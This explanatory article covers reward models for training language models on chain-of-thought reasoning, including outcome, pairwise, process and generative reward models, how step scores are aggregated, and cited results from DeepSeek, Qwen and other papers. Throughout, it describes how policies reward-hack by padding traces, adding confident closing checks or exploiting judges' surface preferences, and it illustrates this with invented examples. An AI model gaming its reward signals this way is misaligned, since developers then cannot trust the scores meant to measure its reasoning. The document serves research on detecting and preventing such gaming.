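# Learned reward models for training on chain-of-thought reasoning, and how surface features get rewarded

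## Chains of thought, learned rewards and surface features

A chain of thought, or trace, is the step-by-step reasoning that a large language model writes before it gives an answer. For example, if asked how long a train journey from 14:40 to 17:15 takes, a model might write that 14:40 to 17:40 would be 180 minutes, subtract 25, and then answer 155. Developers can train a model on such text by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several traces, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may itself be a model, called a reward model, that learned from labelled examples what good reasoning looks like. If sound reasoning in those examples came with long solutions, tidy layout and confident wording, the reward model may reward those features in themselves. The model in training then produces more of them, whether or not its reasoning improves.

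Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the standard notation in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. For a problem *p*, the language model writes a trace τ = (τ₁, …, τₙ) of *n* steps, from which a final answer *a* can be extracted. A reward model is a function R that takes the problem, the trace and sometimes extra material such as a reference answer, and returns a number. It takes only text as input and has no access to the computation that produced the trace.

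### How reinforcement learning changes a model

The policy is the model being trained. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes it as writing an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and the text so far. Because each token is drawn from these probabilities, the policy usually writes a different answer when run again on the same question. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, rather than editing its answers, to make some answers more probable and others less.

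*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a scorer rated all 512. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each answer's score with the average for its question, reinforcing answers above the average and discouraging those below. After 10,400 such steps, in which it was shown no worked solutions, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

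Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to predict the next token of an example text. RLHF works on whole responses, and the policy learns which ones are better rather than what to write. But when one score covers a whole response, a high score makes every part of it more probable, both the decisive step and the filler before it.

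### What a rule can check

R1-Zero's scorer contained no neural network. For mathematics, it compared the final answer, which the model had to put in a fixed format, with the known answer. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. A second, equally weighted reward checked that the model had placed its reasoning between the right tags. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists three advantages of scoring with a program: it returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute, and does not give the policy a higher score for flattery.

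A rule of this sort works only for problems with a checkable result, so it can't score an essay, which has no reference answer. As Liu and colleagues point out, it also usually scores only the final result, not the steps. A lucky guess of 155 therefore earns as much reward as a derivation.

Within mathematics, proofs are the hardest case for rule-checking. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach a correct answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors", and that many theorem-proving tasks have no numerical answer to compare. They also found that models trained on final answers were poor judges of proofs, often accepting ones with obvious logical flaws. They therefore had mathematicians grade sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and trained a language model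 to reproduce those grades. The model's grades were then used as the reward for a second model that wrote proofs. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

The main advantage of learned rewards is that they can score any text, including a proof, an essay, or a single step in the middle of a trace. But a learned scorer is an approximation fitted to a finite set of examples, and a policy in training keeps producing text unlike those examples. Pan and colleagues note that even a slight rewording creates an input that was probably not in the reward model's training data, which helps explain why scores can change considerably when only the surface of a text changes.

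### Surface features and reward hacking

A surface feature is a property of the text that can change without making the reasoning more or less sound. For example, turning the train solution into a numbered list changes only its layout. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the designers wanted the score to measure, as when a policy learns to end every solution with "I have double-checked this" without checking anything.

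*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as r\* − r̃, where r\* is what the developers want and r̃ is the score they use. In its account, hacking occurs when training shifts probability toward outputs that maximise r̃ while r\* gets worse. This is slightly stricter than the definition above, which also covers a policy that pads its answers without making them less accurate.

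Detecting any of this requires a gold label, which is a trusted judgement of correctness that comes from outside the reward model and that the policy never sees, such as one from an answer key. Two figures measure how well a reward model agrees with gold labels. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that the reward model accepts, so accepting 30 of 200 wrong solutions gives a rate of 15%. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the reward model ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. A model that orders 90 of 100 such pairs correctly has an AUC of 0.9, and random guessing gives 0.5. A reward model with a respectable AUC can still be unsafe to train against, because training moves the policy toward whichever wrong solutions score well, while AUC is measured on wrong solutions drawn at random from a test set.

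Some visible features of a trace are part of what makes its reasoning sound. The train solution, for example, fails without the subtraction of 25 minutes. Other features only correlate with good reasoning. Length can be either kind of feature. A proof by cases that omits a case is shorter than a complete proof, and the omission makes it wrong. A paragraph that restates the question adds length but no support.

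Whether longer traces are more often correct depends on which traces are compared. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 answers per question from each of four reasoning models. On competition mathematics, one 49-billion-parameter model was right 63.4% of the time using its shortest trace for each question and 28.9% using its longest. *ShorterBetter* (2025) found that two smaller models' wrong traces were on average more than 5,000 tokens longer than their right ones on the same problem. But Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions need longer reasoning. Very short traces can fail too. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked ten answers to each question by length and found that a reasoning model's accuracy first rose with length and then fell.

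None of this establishes that length itself is the cause. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which studied a small model that checks claims against documents, found the same rise and fall and attributed it partly to difficulty, since harder cases lead to longer reasoning. Hassid and colleagues came closer to a causal test by fine-tuning two models on the shortest, longest or randomly chosen traces. Training on the short traces improved performance, while training on the long ones brought no significant gain. Methods like GRPO compare answers to the same question, so the within-question figures are the relevant ones. By those figures, a scorer that simply favoured length would often favour the wrong answer.

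Wording is ambiguous in the same way. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the traces during R1-Zero's training and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. The rule-based reward gave no credit for those words, so their spread alongside rising accuracy suggests that the rethinking they signal was useful. A reward model trained on such traces could learn to reward the word "wait" even when no rethinking follows.

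### An invented example

Take the train question again and suppose the policy has two ways of answering it. One is short and right:

> From 14:40 to 17:40 is 180 minutes. Take off 25. The answer is 155.

The other is long, fluent and wrong:

> Let us work through this carefully, step by step. First, from 14:40 to 15:00 is 20 minutes. Next, from 15:00 to 17:00 is exactly two hours, or 120 minutes. Finally, from 17:00 to 17:15 is a further 15 minutes. Adding these together, 20 + 120 + 15 = 145. Let me double-check each interval: all three are correct. The answer is therefore 145.

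All three intervals are correct, but the error is in the sum. Suppose a reward model has learned to favor explicit steps and a closing check, and scores the short solution 0.6 and the long one 0.9. It may rank most other pairs correctly and have a high overall AUC. At the start of training, the policy writes the long solution 20% of the time.

An idealised update multiplies each solution's probability by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η sets the step size, then rescales the two probabilities to sum to one. With η at about 1.35, the reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the long solution by 1.5 in each round.

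| Round | Share of long, wrong solutions | Average reward | Accuracy by gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.66 | 80% |
| 5 | 65% | 0.80 | 35% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.88 | 6% |

By round 10 the policy writes the correct solution in about one of sixteen attempts, even though the average reward alone would make the run look like a success. At that point, even a corrected scorer would have few correct solutions left to reinforce.

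Real training differs from this in ways that may reduce the error or make it worse. The policy answers thousands of questions with one set of parameters, so correct verdicts on other questions may limit the error, but a habit rewarded on one question can also spread to others. A real policy also has more than two solutions to choose from, and it can write one that is longer than any in the reward model's training examples, with three closing checks instead of one.

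### The turn to rule-checked rewards

Around 2025, developers moved to rewards assigned by rule-based checks for mathematics and code. Lambert calls this method the newest type of post-training. According to Shao and colleagues, rewarding correct final answers took models from poor to near-perfect results in a single year on competitions such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

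Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether the models scored whole solutions or individual steps, because they had observed that such models "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". They added that retraining a reward model to keep up takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the first version of DeepSeek's report listed step-scoring models among its failed attempts. That version stated that a model-based step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether one is correct.

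The curve DeepSeek published as an illustration comes from a different reward model, one trained to rate helpfulness. As training went on, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. This is good evidence that a policy can gain reward while losing reasoning ability, but only indirect evidence about reward models built for mathematics.

In a later controlled comparison, *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition problems, once with a rule that checked the answer and once with a reward model that had learned from human preferences and never saw a reference answer. Accuracy on a standard test of 500 problems rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with the rule and to 78.8% with the reward model, with no sign of the collapse that DeepSeek feared. But each run scored only about 61,000 sampled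 answers, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero, so the experiment doesn't test DeepSeek's warning, which was about large-scale training.

The reward model had a clear advantage outside checkable domains. On general questions with reference answers, replacing an answer-checker with the reward model raised the trained model's win rate in a conversation benchmark from 35.1% to 47.8%, and training on open-ended chat prompts raised it to 61.2%. Models trained with the reward model wrote longer replies as their training prompts became more open-ended. But on a second benchmark that adjusted for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still led the one trained with rule-based rewards, 77.0% to 62.8%, so length and formatting do not account for the whole gain.

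DeepSeek still used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety when training the final R1 model. Guo and colleagues confined the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, because they had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the trace as well. They had no reliable reward for writing and similar tasks, and called large-scale reinforcement learning on those tasks an open problem.

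The company's next approach, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces the older reward models, which output only a number, with the policy network itself. The network judges answers against written criteria, or rubrics, and is trained to judge well. Rubrics make the standard explicit, but the reward can still differ from the quality it is meant to measure. In one case reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training.

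## How a model is trained to score reasoning

Most reward models for reasoning begin as language models already trained on mathematical text. Developers replace the final layer, which assigns a probability to every possible next token, with a small layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a formula that measures the disagreement between these numbers and a set of labels. The choice of label and loss determines what the number means.

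### One score for a whole solution

An outcome reward model reads the problem and the complete trace and outputs a score r between 0 and 1. Its label y is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an early model of this type and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions to grade-school problems. The labels cost little, because a program can sample solutions and compare their final answers with a key. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

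L = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Suppose the model gives a score of 0.9 to the long train solution above, which ends in 145. Since the solution is incorrect (y = 0), the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. For a correct solution, the same score would give a loss of only 0.11.

A score trained with this loss estimates how often solutions that look alike to the network had the right answer in the training data. Take a group of solutions that the network cannot tell apart, so that all of them get the same score r, and let q be the share with the right answer. The expected loss for the group is −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r), which is smallest at r = q.

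The meaning of a score also depends on the mix of right and wrong solutions in the training data. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) used equal numbers of each. With that mix, a score of 0.8 means that a solution like this one is four times as common among right solutions as among wrong ones. If a policy solves only 20% of its problems, the odds that a solution is right start at one to four, so a solution scored 0.8 is right only half the time.

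As with rule-based checks, the label covers only the answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that this mislabels solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, though it cites earlier work in which outcome models trained well anyway. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), human readers found errors in the steps of a substantial share of correct-answer solutions from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems.

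### Learning from pairs

For many tasks there is no answer key, but a person can still say which of two answers is better. Each training example then consists of a prompt p, a preferred answer τ⁺ and a rejected answer τ⁻. The usual objective, as Liu and colleagues set it out, comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(τ⁺ preferred) = σ(R(p, τ⁺) − R(p, τ⁻)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

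The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the probability is 69% and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a size of one minus the probability, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training.

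Adding 5 to both scores does not change the formula's result. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the model can add a different constant for each prompt. A solution that scores 1.2 on an algebra problem is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 0.4 on a geometry problem.

The meaning of the score depends on how the pairs were ranked. If people ranked them, the score reflects whatever influenced their choices, including clarity and tone. Developers can also use an answer key to pair a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same question, in which case the preference represents the correctness of the answer. If annotators give ratings instead of choosing between responses, developers can train the model to predict those ratings by minimising the squared error.

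### A score for every step

A process reward model (PRM) outputs a score rᵢ for each step, given the problem and the steps before it. The standard loss adds up the cross-entropy over the steps:

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

The designers of a process reward model (PRM) must decide what counts as a step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues split solutions at blank lines and take the score at the last token of each piece, so a policy that uses more blank lines receives more scores. Some PRMs keep the language model's original output layer. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), for example, the step score is the probability of a special token meaning "no error". The solution's score is the product of the step scores, which is one of several ways to combine them.

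The harder matter is where the step labels yᵢ come from.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels that classify steps in solutions to competition math problems as good, neutral or bad. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a common labeling procedure. Annotators look for the first significant error, which is a step that uses wrong reasoning or rules out the right answer unless it is revised. They label the steps before it correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. These labels are good but expensive, since the annotators must understand the mathematics.

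**Sampled continuations.** In Math-Shepherd, Wang, Li and colleagues labeled reasoning steps without human annotators. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated it by having a second model, the completer, continue the solution from that step eight times. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. This method produced step labels for about 440,000 solutions.

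But the label estimates whether the completer will succeed from a given step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a network trained on it is therefore a value model, which predicts future success, whereas a PRM should judge the step itself. A completer may reach the right answer by repairing a false step, or fail after a correct one because the rest of the problem is too hard for it.

**Location of the first error.** To label training data for the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, the same researchers combined sampling with a 72-billion-parameter language model prompted to check each solution step by step. They kept a solution only if both methods agreed on where the first error was, and they dropped every step after that error because they considered the validity of later steps irrelevant. In a trial on 860,000 solutions, this filter kept about 40%. A model trained on the solutions it kept found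 errors about as well as one trained on the language model's labels for the full set. Because the later steps were dropped, the finished model still scores text that follows a mistake but was never trained on labels for such text.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that includes the location of the first error. Its network predicts h(t), the probability that step t goes wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the whole trace is right, S, is the product of all the terms 1 − h(t). The probability that the first error falls at step z is h(z) multiplied by the terms 1 − h(t) for the steps before z. For a right trace, the loss is −log S. For a wrong one, it is −log(1 − S) minus the logarithm of the probability that the first error falls at the labelled step. If a three-step trace has h values of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.1 and the first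 error is at step 2, S is 0.34, the probability of the labelled location is 0.57, and the loss is 0.98. "Wrong" here means that the trace can no longer produce the right answer, and the training labels came from Math-Shepherd, so h(t) too is partly a forecast of whether the trace will reach that answer.

### One trace, several labels

An invented solution to the train question shows how much these labels can differ. Its second step mistakenly counts 35 minutes from 17:15 to 17:40 instead of 25.

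| Step | Judged on its own | Continuations that reach 155 | Soft label | Hard label | First-error label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 14:40 to 17:40 is 180 minutes. | right | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 17:40 is 35 minutes after 17:15. | wrong | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| 180 − 35 = 145. | right | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | dropped |
| The answer is 145. | wrong | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | dropped |

The subtraction in the third step is correct, so an annotator who judged that step alone would pass it, while one who followed the procedure in *AutoPRM* would mark it incorrect. The hard label marks even the false second step as correct, because three continuations corrected the error. Only the final answer gets a zero, so the hard label differs little from an outcome model's label. The Qwen filter would discard this trace because a competent reader would locate the error at step 2, while the sampling method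 locates it at step 4.

Existing process reward models (PRMs) show signs of this shift toward judging the final answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues checked where several public PRMs gave their lowest score. For four of them, including Math-Shepherd's, it fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions.

They also trained otherwise similar 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different labels and tested them in two ways. The first test, ProcessBench, measures whether a model can find the first wrong step in solutions to problems of up to olympiad level, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). The model must also recognise when a solution has no error, and its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty and error-free solutions. In the second test, the PRM chose one of eight answers to each question, and only the final answer counted.

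| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Prompted language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

The two middle rows use the same solutions, so the difference between them comes from the labels. The human row is harder to compare because its solutions differ too, but it has the smallest training set and the best error detection. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the model trained on Qwen's sampled continuations recognised only 54.4% of error-free solutions as error-free, compared with 95.4% for the model trained on the language model's labels. That fits the suspicion that completers fail on hard problems even when they continue from sound steps, and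 that the PRM learns to reject those steps.

The last column barely measures step quality. Its values span only 1.6 points, the order of the top three rows is reversed, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the four models. A PRM also loses points on this test when it correctly gives a low score to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

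With more data and the agreement filter, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM reached an F1 of 73.5 and scored 67.6% when selecting answers, beating the majority vote. ProcessBench also includes 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The Qwen model located the error in 56.0% of them, compared with 14.7% for Math-Shepherd's PRM. Better labels produced a large gain, but the Qwen model still missed the error in 44% of these solutions.

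### Models that write before they score

The models described so far output a number directly. A generative reward model gives its verdict in words, so it can write an assessment first. The simplest version in *Generative Verifiers* takes the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" as input. Training uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss to raise the probability of the correct word, "Yes" or "No", and the score is the probability of "Yes".

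A second version writes a step-by-step check before giving its verdict. To make training examples, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues gave a language model a reference solution, had it write checks, and kept those that ended in the correct verdict. The trained model works without a reference solution. It writes 32 separate checks and averages the probability of "Yes" across them to get the score.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains the judge by reinforcement learning instead, so it needs no example checks. The judge reads two answers to a question, reasons at length and names the better one. It earns +1 for a correct choice and −1 otherwise, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning that came before correct verdicts. To score more than two answers, the judge compares them in pairs, and an Elo rating converts the wins and losses into scores. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, split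 the assessment into two passes. In the first, the judge picks a few criteria that matter for the case and notes possible faults. In the second, it rereads the answers with those faults in mind. The reward again depends on the final verdict, apart from a penalty for breaking the required format. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, also supervise an intermediate judgement of whether each sentence agrees with the supporting documents.

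A prompted judge needs no special training. A developer gives a general language model the problem, the solution and an instruction to grade, and reads a score from its output. The score often comes from the judge's logits, the raw numbers that the model assigns to all possible next tokens. The probability of a token is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of that quantity over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by that of "No" cancels the sum, which leaves

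log [P(Yes) / P(No)] = z(Yes) − z(No) = d

If only these two words are possible, P(Yes) = σ(d), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to two words instead of two answers. Either P(Yes) or the gap d can serve as the reward, and both rank solutions in the same order, but P(Yes) levels off as d grows. It is 0.982 at d = 4 and 0.9997 at d = 8. Suppose a reassuring closing phrase raises the gap from 4 to 5. The reward rises by only 0.011 if it is the probability, but by a full point if it is the gap, as it would from any other starting value. Because the gap has no upper limit, a policy trained on it can keep increasing its reward by making the judge more certain about solutions it already accepts.

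*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used a model that compares the answer with a reference, and took that model's confidence as the reward for training in subjects beyond mathematics and code.

### What the losses leave open

All of these losses depend only on the network's output and the label, not on how the network arrived at that output. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the network use any feature of the text that predicts the label.

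Suppose a training set has 1,000 steps, half of them valid, and the phrase "let me double-check" appears in 90% of the valid steps and 20% of the invalid ones. A network that detected only this phrase, and ignored the mathematics, would learn to score steps with it at 0.82 (450 valid out of 550) and steps without it at 0.11 (50 valid out of 450). Its average cross-entropy loss would be 0.42, which is 40% lower than the 0.69 for a network that scored every step 0.5.

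A network that verified every step could bring the loss to zero, so the objective favours verification where the network is capable of it. But spotting a phrase is much easier than redoing algebra in a single pass, and a network can verify the steps it can follow and rely on the phrase for the rest. Judging by the phrase alone gives the wrong label on only 150 of the 1,000 steps. The pairwise loss has the same weakness, because giving the phrase some weight lowers the loss if preferred answers contain it more often than rejected ones.

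More accurate labels help, as the ProcessBench results show, but a PRM trained on them still predicts whether a step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a program that checks a step against a rule from a PRM, which predicts the result of a check and can therefore be gamed. The paper also mentions recent work that trains step verifiers on labels from formal verification tools. These verifiers still make predictions, even though their training labels can be exact.

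Having the judge write an assessment before it chooses does not close the gap in the objective either. *Reward Reasoning Model* rewards its judge for choosing the right answer, whatever its reasoning said. A judge that picked the more polished answer and then wrote a plausible critique would earn +1 whenever that answer was also the correct one, just as a model trained on final-answer rewards is rewarded for a lucky guess.

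### Can a judge that reasons check the work?

Still, such a judge can at least check the work. Given the long train solution, it can write out 20 + 120 + 15, get 155 and see that the solution gives 145. A network that scores in one pass has to do this in its internal layers, with the same amount of computation for every problem.

In a word problem from *Generative Verifiers*, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The solution overlooks the word "each" and charges $8 instead of $16. A conventional outcome model scored this solution 0.999, while a model that wrote out its checks recomputed the price and scored it 0.0015. On a harder problem, where the solution had an algebra error, the conventional model gave 0.827 and the written checks averaged 0.438, which suggests that many of the checks missed the error.

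The best controlled evidence comes from *Reward Reasoning Model*, which compares its judges with DirectJudge, a judge trained on the same data from the same starting models that answers without reasoning. On the reasoning section of RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two answers, reasoning raised accuracy from 79.5% to 90.0% at 7 billion parameters and from 90.9% to 98.3% at 32 billion. The benefit was specific to that section. The larger judge did worse with reasoning on difficult chat questions (81.1% against 85.1%), and its gain over the whole benchmark was under one point.

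RewardBench may also be too easy to settle the question. Skywork-Reward, a 27-billion-parameter model that outputs only a score, got 98.1% on the same reasoning section. But when it had to choose among 32 answers to each competition mathematics problem, it chose correctly 56.3% of the time, against 89.8% for the larger reasoning judge. A scorer can apparently do well on RewardBench without the ability that the second test requires, although these two models also differ in their starting point and training data. The evidence is also limited for traces, because the reasoning judge was trained on finished solutions, with the intermediate thinking removed from every answer.

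ProcessBench tests step-by-step checking. In the comparison that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues published in January 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, only prompted to act as a judge, reached an F1 of 87.9, ahead of the best trained PRM at 78.3 and GPT-4o at 61.9. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, scored 71.5, ahead of the larger but non-reasoning Qwen2.5-72B at 61.2. On olympiad problems, QwQ found the first error in 61.4% of faulty solutions, compared with 38.7% for the larger model, but it recognised only 54.6% of clean solutions as clean, compared with 92.6%. Some of QwQ's advantage in finding errors therefore came with many more false alarms. o1-mini avoided this problem, recognising 95.6% of the clean solutions.

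Liu and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that generative reward models typically beat score-only ones built on the same base model, and that models that are better at solving problems tend to be better judges, especially in mathematics and code. They also warn that accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the policy determines what the judge reads. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 on a policy's ordinary answers, but some still accepted answers that contained no solution, such as a single opening brace.

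## How step scores become a training signal

A PRM scores each step of a trace, but an algorithm such as GRPO usually needs one reward per answer. Developers therefore combine the step scores into a single number, using a formula called an aggregation rule. The rule determines whether a policy can raise its reward just by writing more steps.

### Four aggregation rules

The common rules for combining step scores r₁, …, rₖ are the sum, the mean, the minimum and the last score, rₖ. An invented trace has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, and the third step contains an error. Suppose the policy learns to insert, before the last step, three sentences that restate earlier results, and the PRM scores each of them 0.95.

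| Rule | Original trace | With three restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.70 | 5.55 |
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.793 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Last step | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The error is still there, but the sum has doubled and the mean has risen by 0.118. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, derive the change in the mean for any trace. Let r̄ be the average score of the k original steps and r̄ᵢₙₛ the average score of the m inserted ones. The new mean is (k·r̄ + m·r̄ᵢₙₛ) / (k + m). Subtracting the old mean, r̄, leaves

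change = m / (k + m) × (r̄ᵢₙₛ − r̄)

In the example, the mean rises by 3/7 × (0.95 − 0.675), or 0.118. Padding therefore raises the mean only if it scores above the average of the original trace. Ten restatements would bring the mean to 0.871, and no number of them could bring it above 0.95. The sum has no such limit, because every step with a positive score adds to it.

Under the same formula, padding raises the scores of bad traces most. A sound trace with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 has a mean of 0.875, and three restatements raise it by only 0.032. Adding the padding to both traces shrinks the sound trace's lead over the flawed one from 0.2 to 0.114.

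All this assumes that the inserted restatements don't change the scores of the other steps. A PRM reads each step together with the text before it, so the restatements cannot affect the first three scores, but they may well affect the fourth. This is a weakness of the last-step rule, which uses only one score. The rule also misses the error at step 3 unless the PRM gives the last step a low score because of it, and a PRM trained without labels after the first error may not do so. Tests by Shihab and colleagues show that some PRMs score real restatements above average and others do not.

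Using the minimum step score creates a different bias, toward traces with fewer steps. If a PRM wrongly gives low scores to 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, a sound four-step trace has a 19% chance of at least one such error, and a twenty-step one has a 64% chance. A policy can lower that risk by merging or omitting steps.

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, compared the mean and the minimum step score as training rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five-option medical exam questions without using the answer key. A medical PRM scored the steps, and a trace with no readable final answer earned zero. Training on the minimum raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75. Training on the mean lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, even though the reward approached its maximum of 1.0. They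 attribute the failure of the mean to dilution by extra high-scoring steps, but this is an inference, because their comparison plots accuracy and reward, not the number of steps.

*ScalePRM* (2025) did observe the extra steps. It describes a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average step score and 60% to an overall verdict, and reports that both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily during training. A different scheme, with no penalty tied to the number of steps, drove the policy to single-step solutions. *rePIRL* (2026), a method that trains the PRM alongside the policy, uses the average instead of the sum in the PRM's loss to guard against hacking. By the arithmetic above, averaging limits the reward from padding but does not remove the incentive to pad.

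In the medical experiments, training on the minimum step score helped the Llama model. Fan and colleagues took a majority vote over 16 answers from the trained model and got 74.9% right across four datasets. Using the same PRM only to pick the best of 16 answers from the untrained model gave 70.0%. For a much smaller policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, picking gave 63.3% and training gave 61.4%.

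### Credit for individual steps

Instead of rewarding the whole trace, an algorithm can credit each step separately. In standard reinforcement learning, the credit for step t is the return, which adds up the rewards from that step onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Summing rewards this way suits a game in which points accumulate, but an argument does not become sounder just because it contains more good sentences.

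*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) attributes reward hacking with PRMs mainly to crediting each step with the sum of future rewards. Its method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If step w has the lowest score in the trace, every step up to and including w gets that score as its return, and every later step gets zero. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led to the worst one, and the later steps cannot repair the trace's value.

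For the invented trace, with γ = 1, the two rules give these returns:

| Original step | Score | Summed, original | Summed, padded | Minimum, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.70 | 5.55 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 4.65 | 0.30 |
| 3 (error) | 0.3 | 1.00 | 3.85 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Under summed credit, the padding almost quadruples the return of the faulty step, simply because that step comes before the padding. (The algorithm later subtracts a baseline, so what counts is how these numbers compare with those of other answers.)

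PURE needs only one change to existing code. It multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight proportional to e^(−rᵢ/T), with the weights scaled to add up to one, and then sums as usual. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the faulty step in the example gets 97% of the weight, and the weighted sum is 0.31, close to the true minimum of 0.30.

When step scores can be negative, summing them can give negative credit to a high-scoring step, as happened in a nine-step answer from one of the training runs. The first three steps planned the solution and the other six carried it out, with the first mistake at step 5. Summed credit was 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning steps and negative for all six solution steps, including step 4, which the PRM had scored 0.90. Updating the policy on this credit teaches it to plan but not to solve the problem. When credit was based on the minimum instead of the sum,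 it was negative for all nine steps and lowest at the first mistake.

For the main experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. They compared it with a rule that checked final answers, and with a mixture in which the PRM scored everything and the rule added a reward on a random tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The PRM runs in the table used the minimum.

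| Base model | Untrained | Rule only | PRM only | PRM plus rule on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
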